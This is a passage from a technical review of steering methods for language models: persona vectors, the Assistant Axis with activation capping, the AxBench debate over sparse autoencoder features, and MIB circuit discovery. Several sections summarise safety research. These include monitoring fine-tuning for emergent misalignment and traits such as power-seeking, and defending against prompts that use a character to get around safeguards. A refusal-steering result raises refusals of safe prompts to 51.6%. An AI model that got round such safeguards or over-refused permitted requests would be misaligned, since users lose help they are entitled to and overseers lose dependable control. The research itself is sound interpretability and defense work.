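Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair, but the later probes might instead be reading different directions. The added vector stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it, and a probe that reads a different direction would not detect it. Under either explanation, the difference between averages steered better than the probe's weights, as Li and colleagues also found in attention heads.

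The vectors computed as differences between averages affected other emotions less than the other kind did, but their largest effect on the intended emotion was also smaller.

### Persona vectors and limits on traits

Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions for character traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. Researchers can reduce a trait by subtracting its vector while the model generates text. When fine-tuning examples show an unwanted trait, they can also add its vector during training, a technique called preventative steering. The added vector already shifts the model's activations toward the trait, so fine-tuning changes the weights less to produce it. The researchers stop adding the vector once training ends.

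In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier work supporting this technique had measured only capability. They fine-tuned three models on examples of hallucination while adding the hallucination vector at different strengths, then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench test.

| Model | Harmful compliance, no vector | Harmful compliance, strongest vector |
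|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination score stayed at 70% or above in all three models, so the vector changed safety far more than the trait it was meant to suppress. This side effect was not visible in MMLU scores, which varied by at most 2.1 points as the strength increased. The change happened to improve safety, perhaps because it counteracted damage from the training examples, which seemed to weaken refusals on their own. With sycophancy, the side effects were smaller and less consistent, and harmful compliance in Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

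Researchers can also use these directions to monitor a model without changing it, by projecting its activations onto them. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applies this to fine-tuning that unintentionally makes a model misbehave more widely. The method finds directions for seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy, in the original model, then measures the activations along each direction at every training checkpoint.

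In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a direction to monitor conversations. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play up to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the average activation for each. They then subtracted the average across characters from each model's normal assistant activation to get a single direction, the Assistant Axis. Activations along this axis stayed high in conversations about coding and writing, but fell in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the model's own nature.

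A low reading indicates a higher risk of harmful answers but does not guarantee them. In Qwen, the angel and demon characters had similar readings, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across all characters, the reading had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful responses on the next turn.

To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues replaced the fixed push with a floor, which they call activation capping:

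h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activation h onto it, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 4 and the projection is 1, the minimum in the formula is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the projection to 4. If the projection is already 6, the minimum is 0 and the activation stays the same. Adding 3v every time would have raised the second projection to 9, even though it was already above τ.

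Capping was useful only when it covered several layers, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. It reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that used a character to get around the model's safeguards, without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues picked the best of many settings using these same tests, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

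The right floor also depends on the input. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set on English text don't transfer to other languages. If a language's normal readings are below the English floor, capping will change even ordinary answers in that language.

### Whether a steering vector is unique

Successful steering doesn't show that the model represents the trait along the chosen vector. Suppose that, on a given prompt, raising the stream's first coordinate by 1 raises the logit of a polite word by 2, while the second coordinate affects no logit. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 5) to the stream then changes the output in the same way, even though the two vectors point 79 degrees apart.

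Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument in general form. For a small push, the logits change by approximately αJv, where the matrix J contains the rate at which each logit changes with each coordinate of the stream. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

and adding v₀ to the steering vector makes no difference to the output. Any multiple of v₀ works too, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. But J changes with the prompt. For two vectors to be equivalent everywhere, v₀ has to have no effect on any prompt, which is a much stronger requirement. The approximation also becomes less accurate as the push gets larger.

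Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added a random perpendicular unit vector to each steering vector. On average, this changed the trait scores by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, both below 0.2, the usual cutoff for a negligible effect.

How much this shows depends on the length of the original vector. The addition turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but a vector of length 5 by only 11 degrees. Raj's random directions also had almost no effect on behaviour, so one would expect a random addition to leave a working vector's effect mostly intact. The two studies are compatible because many vectors can have the same effect even if a randomly chosen one rarely does.

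In a second test, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the usual difference between average activations with the direction along which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54), yet the scores of text steered with each differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Several directions may control sentiment, but the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing both sets of scores with those of unsteered text.

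The fact that different vectors can steer equally well matters most when researchers use the same vector for steering and monitoring. In the example above, (1, 5) steers just as well as (1, 0), but projecting onto (1, 5) would mostly measure the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with politeness.

### Concepts that don't follow a straight line

Adding a fixed vector assumes that it has the intended effect whatever the starting activation, and that it can leave other concepts unchanged. In the idealised version of the linear representation hypothesis, concepts that don't logically interfere have directions at right angles, given a suitable way of measuring angles. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a counterexample in which steering one concept has to affect another, much like the earlier one of three features in a plane.

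Curved representations cause a different problem. Suppose a model stores three categories as points around a circle of radius 1, with the first at (1, 0), the second at (−0.5, 0.87) and the third at (−0.5, −0.87). Adding (−1.5, 0.87) moves the first onto the second. Adding half of that vector moves the first to (0.25, 0.43), which is halfway to the centre of the circle instead of on the edge between the two categories. Adding the full vector to the second gives (−2, 1.73), which is far outside the circle and far from the third.

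*Curveball Steering* (2026) examined this effect using two groups of artificial data points on a curved surface in 512 dimensions. The more the surface curved, the more a method that followed it outperformed a straight push. Stronger straight pushes also moved the points further off the surface. This could help explain why capability losses grow with steering strength, but artificial data cannot show how curved real traits are.

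*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that steering language models along the curve moves their output smoothly from the starting distribution to the target one. Steering in a straight line can still work over short distances, where a curve is nearly straight, so success with CAA doesn't rule out curvature.

Knowing how concepts are arranged may also help predict the side effects of steering. Bigelow and colleagues made a two-dimensional map of emotions from the model's ratings of stories. Steering towards sadness also raised ratings of anger and lowered ratings of happiness, and distances on the map correlated with such effects at 0.65. Raj found a correlation of only 0.29 for overlap between vectors, but the figures are not directly comparable. Bigelow and colleagues built their map from the same kind of ratings they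 used to measure steering, so some agreement was likely. For a group of largely unrelated concepts, the map did not predict the side effects.

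## Sparse autoencoder features and the AxBench dispute

A researcher has to know which trait to contrast before building a steering vector from contrasting examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a long list of directions from unlabelled activations. Researchers disagree about how useful those directions are for steering. In January 2025, the benchmark AxBench ranked SAEs far below a plain written instruction to the model, but later papers have argued that its SAE features were poorly chosen.

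### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on activations from one place in a language model, leaving the model's own weights alone. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which turns an activation x into a much longer list f of feature strengths. The nonlinear function σ sets most of these strengths to zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec. Each column is the direction of one feature, also called its decoder vector. Each feature therefore has encoder weights that determine when it is active and a decoder vector that it adds to the rebuilt activation.

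Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ.

Take an invented SAE with three features, whose decoder vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and let λ be 1. There are several ways to represent the activation (3, 4):

| Feature strengths | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
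|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The penalty favours one feature over two, but also a strength slightly below the correct one, so the best solution leaves an error of (0.3, 0.4). Other designs avoid this shrinkage. *LangFIR* (2026), which looks for language-specific SAE features, describes two alternatives to the penalty on total strength. A top-K SAE keeps only the K strongest features, and a JumpReLU SAE zeroes every strength below a learned threshold. He et al. train JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty on the number of active features, regardless of their strength.

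Real SAEs are far larger. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, trained one on 77 million activation vectors from Llama 3.1 8B. The SAE has 65,536 features for a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates, and at most 256 features are active at once.

The loss does not use concept labels, so researchers name the features after training, usually by asking a language model to summarise the texts that activate each one most strongly. The loss also does not measure effects on later layers. A direction can therefore help rebuild the activation at one layer even if the rest of the model makes little use of it, in which case steering along it would have little effect.

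### Editing a feature's strength or adding its vector

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., May 2024) described a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version, called Golden Gate Claude. The example showed that a single feature could dramatically change a large model's behaviour, but not how many other features would be as effective.

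Researchers steer with features in two main ways. They can change the feature's strength in f, decode the edited list, and put the result back into the model. They can also add a multiple of the feature's decoder vector directly to the activation, without running the SAE.

The first method can introduce reconstruction error. In the example above, the SAE represents (3, 4) with a strength of 4.5 on the third feature. Suppose a researcher raises the first feature from 0 to 2:

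| Method | New activation |
|---|---|
| Decode the edited strengths | (4.7, 3.6) |
| Decode them, then add back the original error | (5, 4) |
| Add twice the decoder vector | (5, 4) |

Decoding changes the activation even without an edit, for example from (3, 4) to (2.7, 3.6). This difference is the reconstruction error. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) decodes without restoring the error. Templeton and colleagues restored it, which makes their edit equivalent to adding a vector to the original activation.

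The size of that vector can still vary with the input. Templeton and colleagues used clamping, which sets a feature to a fixed strength. If the first feature already has a strength of 1.5, clamping it to 2 adds half of its decoder vector, whereas adding twice the vector raises the strength to about 3.5.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) added decoder vectors in its main experiment and tested clamping separately. On a scale from 0 to 2, clamping scored 0.088 on average and addition scored 0.165. The gap is surprising because the two methods should match whenever the feature is inactive. The paper's formula for clamping may explain some of the gap. It subtracts the encoder's raw reading without the threshold that would set an inactive feature to zero, so it can push the activation by an unintended amount.

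### How AxBench tests detection and steering

Wu and colleagues tested two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B at layers 10 and 20 and Gemma-2-9B at layers 20 and 31. For each of the four settings, they sampled 500 concepts from the labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for these models.

Each concept therefore came with an SAE feature. The other methods needed training examples, so Wu and colleagues made 144 per concept by combining texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote to contain the concept with ordinary answers from the Gemma models. If a feature's label is wrong, the SAE is at a disadvantage, because the other methods learn the concept the label describes while the SAE steers with a feature that may represent something else.

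In the detection task, each method must distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Some of the negative texts use a word associated with the concept, but in a different sense. For example, a detector for river banks might have to reject a text about a savings bank.

In the steering task, the model answers ten everyday instructions per concept while the method tries to work the concept into the answer. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and measured the result on the other five. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

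score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a reply to AxBench, gives two examples. With an "alcohol" feature raised, a model asked for the French for "good evening" correctly answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. The answer was rated 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for a score of 1.5. With a "China" feature raised, a model asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama described Beijing instead. That answer was rated 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so it scored 0, although the ordinary average of its ratings is 1.

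This rule stops a method from winning by repeating the concept in every sentence. Because the lowest possible score above zero is 1, an average of 0.165 means that at most about 17% of answers passed all three ratings.

The table gives averages over the four settings. Detection is measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
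| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (small trained additions to weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Fine-tuning all the weights scored 0.676 for steering, but Wu and colleagues tested this only on the smaller model, with 20 concepts. ReFT-r1 is their own method.

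Prompting beat the SAE by a wide margin, and its average lead grew from about 0.55 points in the 2B model to 0.91 in the 9B model. The SAE trailed difference-in-means by much less. When Wu and colleagues compared each method with the SAE concept by concept, counting ties as half a win, prompting won 95% of the time and difference-in-means won 59%. SAEs did look weak as detectors, though, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

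The last two rows matter most for the link between localizing and steering. The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to find a better SAE feature for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. Wrong labels therefore can't fully explain why SAE features steer poorly, since a feature that reliably detects a concept may still be poor at producing it.

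### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues explain this by separating "input features", which detect a concept in the text, from "output features", which promote it in the answer.

To measure both, they use vocabulary projection to list the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder vector favours most. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," raise the feature sharply, and record how probable the highest-ranked token from the list has become, with a small correction for its rank. This takes one run per feature and no examples of the concept.

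One feature in layer 8 is active on words such as "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. Raising the feature's activation moderately had no visible effect, and raising it further made the model repeat "school", as if continuing a text after the word "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, which means that a word such as "hair" became the next token with a probability of at least 81%. At a suitable strength, steering with this feature led the model to write a readable sentence about a girl with messy hair.

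Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Input features were common in the first half of each model and output features in the last third. Few features scored highly on both the input and output measures, and most features in the middle layers scored low on both.

Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 roughly doubled how often steered text contained the expected tokens, while random selections of the same size made no difference. This test is partly circular, because the same 20 tokens determine both the output score and the measure of success. AxBench is a better check, since its judge rates the concept rather than counting tokens. Arad and colleagues repeated its steering task on Gemma-2-9B:

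| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement from better selection, but part of the gain appeared before they selected any features. At layer 20, the score rose by about half without a filter, and the strictest filter then nearly doubled it. At layer 31, it rose 2.8-fold without a filter, and filtering added only another 21%. They also steer differently from Wu and colleagues, because they decode the edited strengths and scale the push by the strongest feature active on the current prompt rather than by the steered feature's own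 maximum.

The filter also removes concepts from the test, because each concept comes with only one feature. The filtered averages therefore cover an easier set than the 500 concepts used for the other rows, and ReFT-r1 and prompting might score higher on that set too.

Even so, the distinction explains why choosing the best detector did not help in AxBench, and it applies to much of SAE research. Nearly all the SAE papers in the survey by Zhang and colleagues chose features by how active they were, which finds input features. The pattern across layers fits AxBench less well. If a shortage of output features had held SAEs back, scores should have been higher in the later layer of each model, but they were slightly lower.

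### Choosing features with labelled posts

Jørgensen and Hansen accept that SAEs did badly in AxBench and attribute this to the features and their labels. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that people gave to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum.

For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and predicted that the post had a given tag when that share passed a threshold. They scored every pair of feature and tag with a version of F1, which combines how many tagged posts the feature catches with how rarely it is active on others. Their settings weight false alarms heavily, so for a tag that appears on 1% of posts, one false alarm counts as much as about ten missed posts. They then dropped tags with too few posts, removed features with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs.

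They clamped these sparse autoencoder features in layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B and added back the autoencoder's reconstruction error. On the tags from several forums, steering scored close to AxBench's LoRA result of about 0.6. Prompting still scored higher overall, but steering nearly matched it on the concept rating alone, so most of the gap came from answers that ignored the instruction or read badly.

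They also steered with 100 random features using the original Neuronpedia labels, and the scores largely agreed with AxBench's. The improvement therefore came from the different way they chose and labelled features rather than from clamping them.

The result complicates the account by Arad and colleagues. Removing the output-score filter lowered performance only modestly, so features that Jørgensen and Hansen chose purely for detecting a tag still steered well. In AxBench, choosing the best detector had not helped at all. One likely reason for the difference is that Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts first and then looked for a feature for each, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched all the pairs and kept the 50 strongest matches. Someone who wants to steer towards one particular concept is in the same position as Wu and colleagues.

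The Stack Exchange tags were also easier concepts than the Neuronpedia labels. Prompting scored higher on the tags, which Jørgensen and Hansen attribute to their being simpler. They present tuning the steering strength for each feature as another difference from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues also report choosing it separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more data to choose it, with 15 instructions at a time instead of five.

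Some of their criticism concerns the judge. A feature they had labelled "training" made a model fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, and the judge gave the answer 0 for the concept. A "Spain" feature made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and that answer also got 0. Neither answer would have scored well overall, but such ratings make it harder to tell whether a feature's label is right.

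Jørgensen and Hansen report that the method did not carry over to Llama-3.1-8B, which they could not steer well with a public set of SAEs.

Jørgensen and Hansen's use of labels weakens one of the main arguments for SAEs, that training them needs no labels. Their results suggest that an SAE does learn directions that can steer a model, but they needed thousands of tagged posts to identify them and could find only concepts that had a tag. Someone with labelled examples could build a steering vector from them directly. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 used 144 examples per concept, at a cost of less than one cent, and scored 0.630 at layer 20 on concepts set by the benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen compare their results with AxBench's published scores, not with vectors built from the same Stack Exchange posts, so they don't establish what the SAE added to the labels.

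An SAE may still save work when a researcher wants many concepts from one set of labels, or wants to browse a model's features without a hypothesis. Jørgensen and Hansen see more use for feature steering in research than in products. They call it "controlled damage" to the model, but value it as a causal test of whether a feature's label is correct.

### Newer ways to choose features

Features chosen by activity can work well for steering some behaviours, as He and colleagues found with refusal. They took one example of a model refusing to help with hacking, found the features that were often and strongly active during the refusal, and added the decoder vector of one of them to the residual stream. In Qwen3-4B, this raised the refusal rate on unsafe prompts from the XSTest benchmark from 68.5% to 95.0%. It also raised the rate on safe prompts that only sound dangerous from 3.2% to 51.6%.

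He and colleagues wanted a feature that would produce refusals whether or not a request was harmful, so the second increase met their goal, though it would be a serious side effect for a developer who wants a safer model. Adding a random feature cut refusals of the unsafe prompts to 2.3%, which confirms that the choice of feature matters. This result is weaker evidence about damage to the model, because He and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so unreadable text would count as compliance.

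A single feature may also cover only part of a concept. In a large SAE, a broad feature can split into several narrower ones, so the top-ranked feature might respond to only some uses of a word. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) proposes including these related features instead of relying on the highest statistical scores.

Morise chooses a whole set of features at once and ignores their labels. The method records how often each feature is active on texts of the desired kind and on texts the model would otherwise produce, then looks for a push that brings the second set of rates closer to the first. It measures the gap for each feature with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

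j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

Here p and q are the two rates, and H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. If a feature is active 50% of the time on the desired texts and 10% on the others, j is about 0.10 nats. If the rates are equal, j is zero.

The algorithm adds features one at a time and recalculates all their strengths after each addition to account for overlap between their directions. It rejects features that would move the activity rates too far from those of ordinary text. It predicts how a push will change the rates by passing the push through the same SAE, so it doesn't need to generate text.

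Morise tested this on seven types of discussion question, such as those about causes, evidence or alternatives. The prompt asked for a question about a topic, and steering had to determine the type. For five of the seven types, steering Gemma-2-9B produced the intended type more often than a written instruction did. No SAE in AxBench did as well against prompting, but the comparison favours steering because Morise reports the best of many strengths and settings for each type. The method also needs far more labelled data than AxBench supplied. In the Llama experiment, Morise used 10,000 to 16,000 generated texts for each question type.

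All these methods search for useful features after training has finished. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) instead changes how the features are trained. It starts at the last layer, where the features have to preserve the model's output probabilities, and works backwards, training each layer's features to predict those of the next layer. A direction that only helps rebuild its own layer's activation no longer lowers the loss, so training is less likely to produce features that later layers don't use.

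## Circuits and learned subspaces in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

A component affects a model's answer only through the later components that use its output. A circuit represents these routes as a set of components and the connections between them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, April 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has one track for comparing ways of finding circuits. A second track is for methods that search a single activation vector for one variable in a computation, such as the digit carried in an addition.

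Both tracks share four tasks:

- Indirect object identification: completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
- Arithmetic: adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits.
- Multiple choice: picking the letter of the right colour when the question itself states the colour.
- The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC): school science questions with four options, in an easy and a hard set.

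The variable track adds RAVEL, a set of prompts about the country, continent and language of cities.

Four of the five models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The fifth is a six-layer transformer trained to solve the first task with a circuit specified in advance, so the correct circuit is known. Not every model is tested on every task. GPT-2 Small, for example, gets only 6% of the multiple-choice questions right, so there is little successful behaviour to explain.

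### Connections as objects

Each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so a researcher can change one term of that sum for a single component. To patch the connection from an attention head to a later feed-forward block, they replace the head's output in that block's input with the head's output on another prompt. Every other component still receives the original output directly.

This is more precise than patching the head, but a model has far more connections than heads. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one feed-forward block. Together with the embedding and the final output, these have 11,611 connections between them, or 32,491 if a head's query, key and value inputs count separately. Testing one connection exactly takes a separate run for each prompt, so testing them all on 1,000 prompts would take at least 11.6 million runs. Mueller and colleagues left out any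 method that took more than a week, and exact patching of connections was practical only on the three smallest models.

### Estimating every connection from three passes

Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced, avoids these runs with the gradient shortcut described earlier. The researcher runs the model forwards on the normal prompt and on a counterfactual one, recording every component's output both times. One backward pass on the normal prompt then gives the gradient at every component's input. The score of the connection from u to v is

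score(u → v) = (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · ∂m/∂xᵥ

Here aᵤ and a′ᵤ are u's outputs on the normal and counterfactual prompts, xᵥ is v's input, and m is the measure of behaviour, such as the difference between two answers' logits. The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Once the three passes are done, each connection costs only this small calculation. (Mueller and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which flips the sign.)

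In the toy model from the first section, the head adds (2, 1) to the stream. The neuron applies ReLU to the second coordinate and adds three times the result to the first coordinate, which is the logit of "Paris". Suppose that on the counterfactual prompt the head adds (0, 0.5) instead and the embedding stays the same.

| Connection | Change in the sender's output | Gradient at the receiver's input | Score |
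|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding → neuron | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 |
| Head → final output | (−2, −0.5) | (1, 0) | −2 |
| Head → neuron | (−2, −0.5) | (0, 3) | −1.5 |
| Neuron → final output | (−1.5, 0) | (1, 0) | −1.5 |

Patching the whole head would lower the logit by 3.5. Of this, 2 comes through the direct route and 1.5 through the neuron. The last two rows show the same 1.5 measured at two points on one route, so adding up all the scores would count it twice.

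The estimates are exact here because the neuron stays active, but they can be poor in a real model. Syed and colleagues compared them with exact patching in a small model that completes Python documentation, and found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large on average. The method fails if m measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. That distance is zero before any patching and can't be negative, so its gradient is zero and every connection gets a score of zero.

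On two of three tasks, ranking connections by their scores still recovered known circuits better than ACDC, a slower algorithm based on exact patching. People had worked out these known circuits by hand, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits are imperfect.

MIB also tests two versions that use integrated gradients. One blends the two prompts' input embeddings in several steps and runs the model on each blend, so five steps take about five times as much compute as one. The other blends each layer's activations separately, which multiplies the compute again by the number of layers.

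### The faithfulness curve

Without a reliable answer key for most models, Mueller and colleagues judge a circuit by how well it works alone. They keep the connections in the circuit, patch all the others with counterfactual values, and compute

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where "empty" means that every connection has been patched. If the logit difference is 4 in the full model and −2 in the empty one, a circuit that reaches 3.4 has a faithfulness of 5.4/6, or 0.9.

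Faithfulness can exceed 1. For example, a circuit that leaves out connections favouring the wrong answer might reach 7, which gives a faithfulness of 1.5. Whether this is good depends on the purpose, so MIB has two scores. Both come from plotting faithfulness against circuit size, from 0.1% of the connections up to all of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, which rewards circuits that do the task well. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, which penalises circuits that do either better or worse than the model.

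Using the whole curve means no one has to pick a circuit size in advance. But the size axis is linear, so circuits with less than a tenth of the connections take up only a tenth of the axis. In GPT-2, a tenth is more than 1,100 connections, far more than a person could easily study. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a method finds circuits small enough to understand.

### Which methods found the best circuits

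The table gives CMD, where 0 is best, for four combinations of model and task. For the model with the known circuit, the second column gives the AUROC for telling real connections from others, where 1 is best.

| Method | Known circuit | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen, indirect object | Qwen, multiple choice | Llama, ARC easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
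| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| The same, blending the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| The same, blending each layer | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
| Attribution patching of neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
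| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Edge attribution patching with blended inputs did best on average across the two scores, but plain edge attribution patching and the version that blends each layer were close. Information flow routes, which compare the vectors that components write and read without intervening, usually did much worse.

Exact patching came first for GPT-2 but fell far behind for Qwen, and on the known circuit it did worse than random scores. This is surprising, because the attribution methods only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave it too few examples because it is so slow. They also note that it tests each connection alone, so it can miss what happens when many change together, for instance through self-repair. The attribution methods have the same weakness, so this can't explain why they did better. The learned mask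 considers many connections at once, but it wasn't the best method.

Neurons did poorly partly because of how MIB scores circuits. For each neuron in a circuit, MIB counts all its outgoing connections toward the circuit's size, in proportion to the neuron's share of its component, so these circuits can't be as sparse. Counterfactual patching produced better circuits than replacing activations with their averages, but the final test also uses counterfactual patching, which gives it an advantage.

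Later that year, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran an open competition on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered the circuit track. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from three kinds of edge attribution patching and from a learned mask that started from attribution scores. On the indirect-object task, this ensemble reached a CPR of 2.43 in GPT-2 and 1.88 in Qwen. On the same private test set, Mueller and colleagues report 1.89 and 1.73 for edge attribution patching with blended inputs, and 2.39 for exact patching in GPT-2. The ensemble clearly improved on edge attribution patching but barely beat exact patching in GPT-2, and the team tested it only on the two smaller language models.

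Nikankin and colleagues instead recomputed the scores on many resamples of the training data and dropped connections that sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. This raised CPR for Llama on the indirect-object task from 2.04 to 2.39. But for Llama on multiple-choice questions, their method had a CMD of 0.45, versus 0.14 or less for the edge attribution methods with counterfactual patching. A third team scored whole paths from input to output, which worked well in GPT-2 and badly in Qwen. Arad and colleagues conclude that no entry was best on both measures.

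### Steering with a circuit

MIB doesn't test steering, but there are several ways to change a circuit. The most direct is to cut connections by replacing what they carry with an average or counterfactual value. In *Circuit Breaking* (2023), Li, Davies and Nadeau reduced toxic text from GPT-2 by cutting 12 of its roughly 11,600 connections, with little damage to its performance on other text. Cutting a connection leaves both components in place, so the sending head's output can still reach the other components that use it. However, the model runs more slowly because different components must now receive different versions of the residual stream.

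Removing a circuit with a high faithfulness score may not change the model's behaviour. A high score means that the circuit can produce the behaviour when everything else is patched, but a second route may produce it too. To rule this out, researchers would need to know whether the circuit is complete, meaning that it contains every relevant connection. Mueller and colleagues could check this only in the model with the known circuit. In the others, they could have measured the model's performance without the circuit, but breaking part of a circuit is often enough to ruin performance, so a large drop wouldn't show that they had found all of it.

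Another approach uses an attribution graph, which describes a model's computation on a single prompt in terms of learned features. Researchers at Anthropic developed these graphs by training a network to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks with sparse features. They hold the attention weights and normalization fixed, so one feature's direct effect on another is proportional to its strength. Researchers group features with similar meanings and change each group together. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examined a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin". Replacing this group with California features made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento". Such experiments are essential because the graph describes the imitation network, which may compute the answer differently from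 the original model.

Researchers can also train only the circuit's weights, using the mask from targeted optimization. This is less precise than cutting connections, because a connection has no weights of its own. The signal from a head to a later block depends on the head's output matrix, which affects every component that reads from the head, and on the block's input matrix, which affects everything the block reads. Training either matrix to change one connection will also change others.

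### Distributed alignment search

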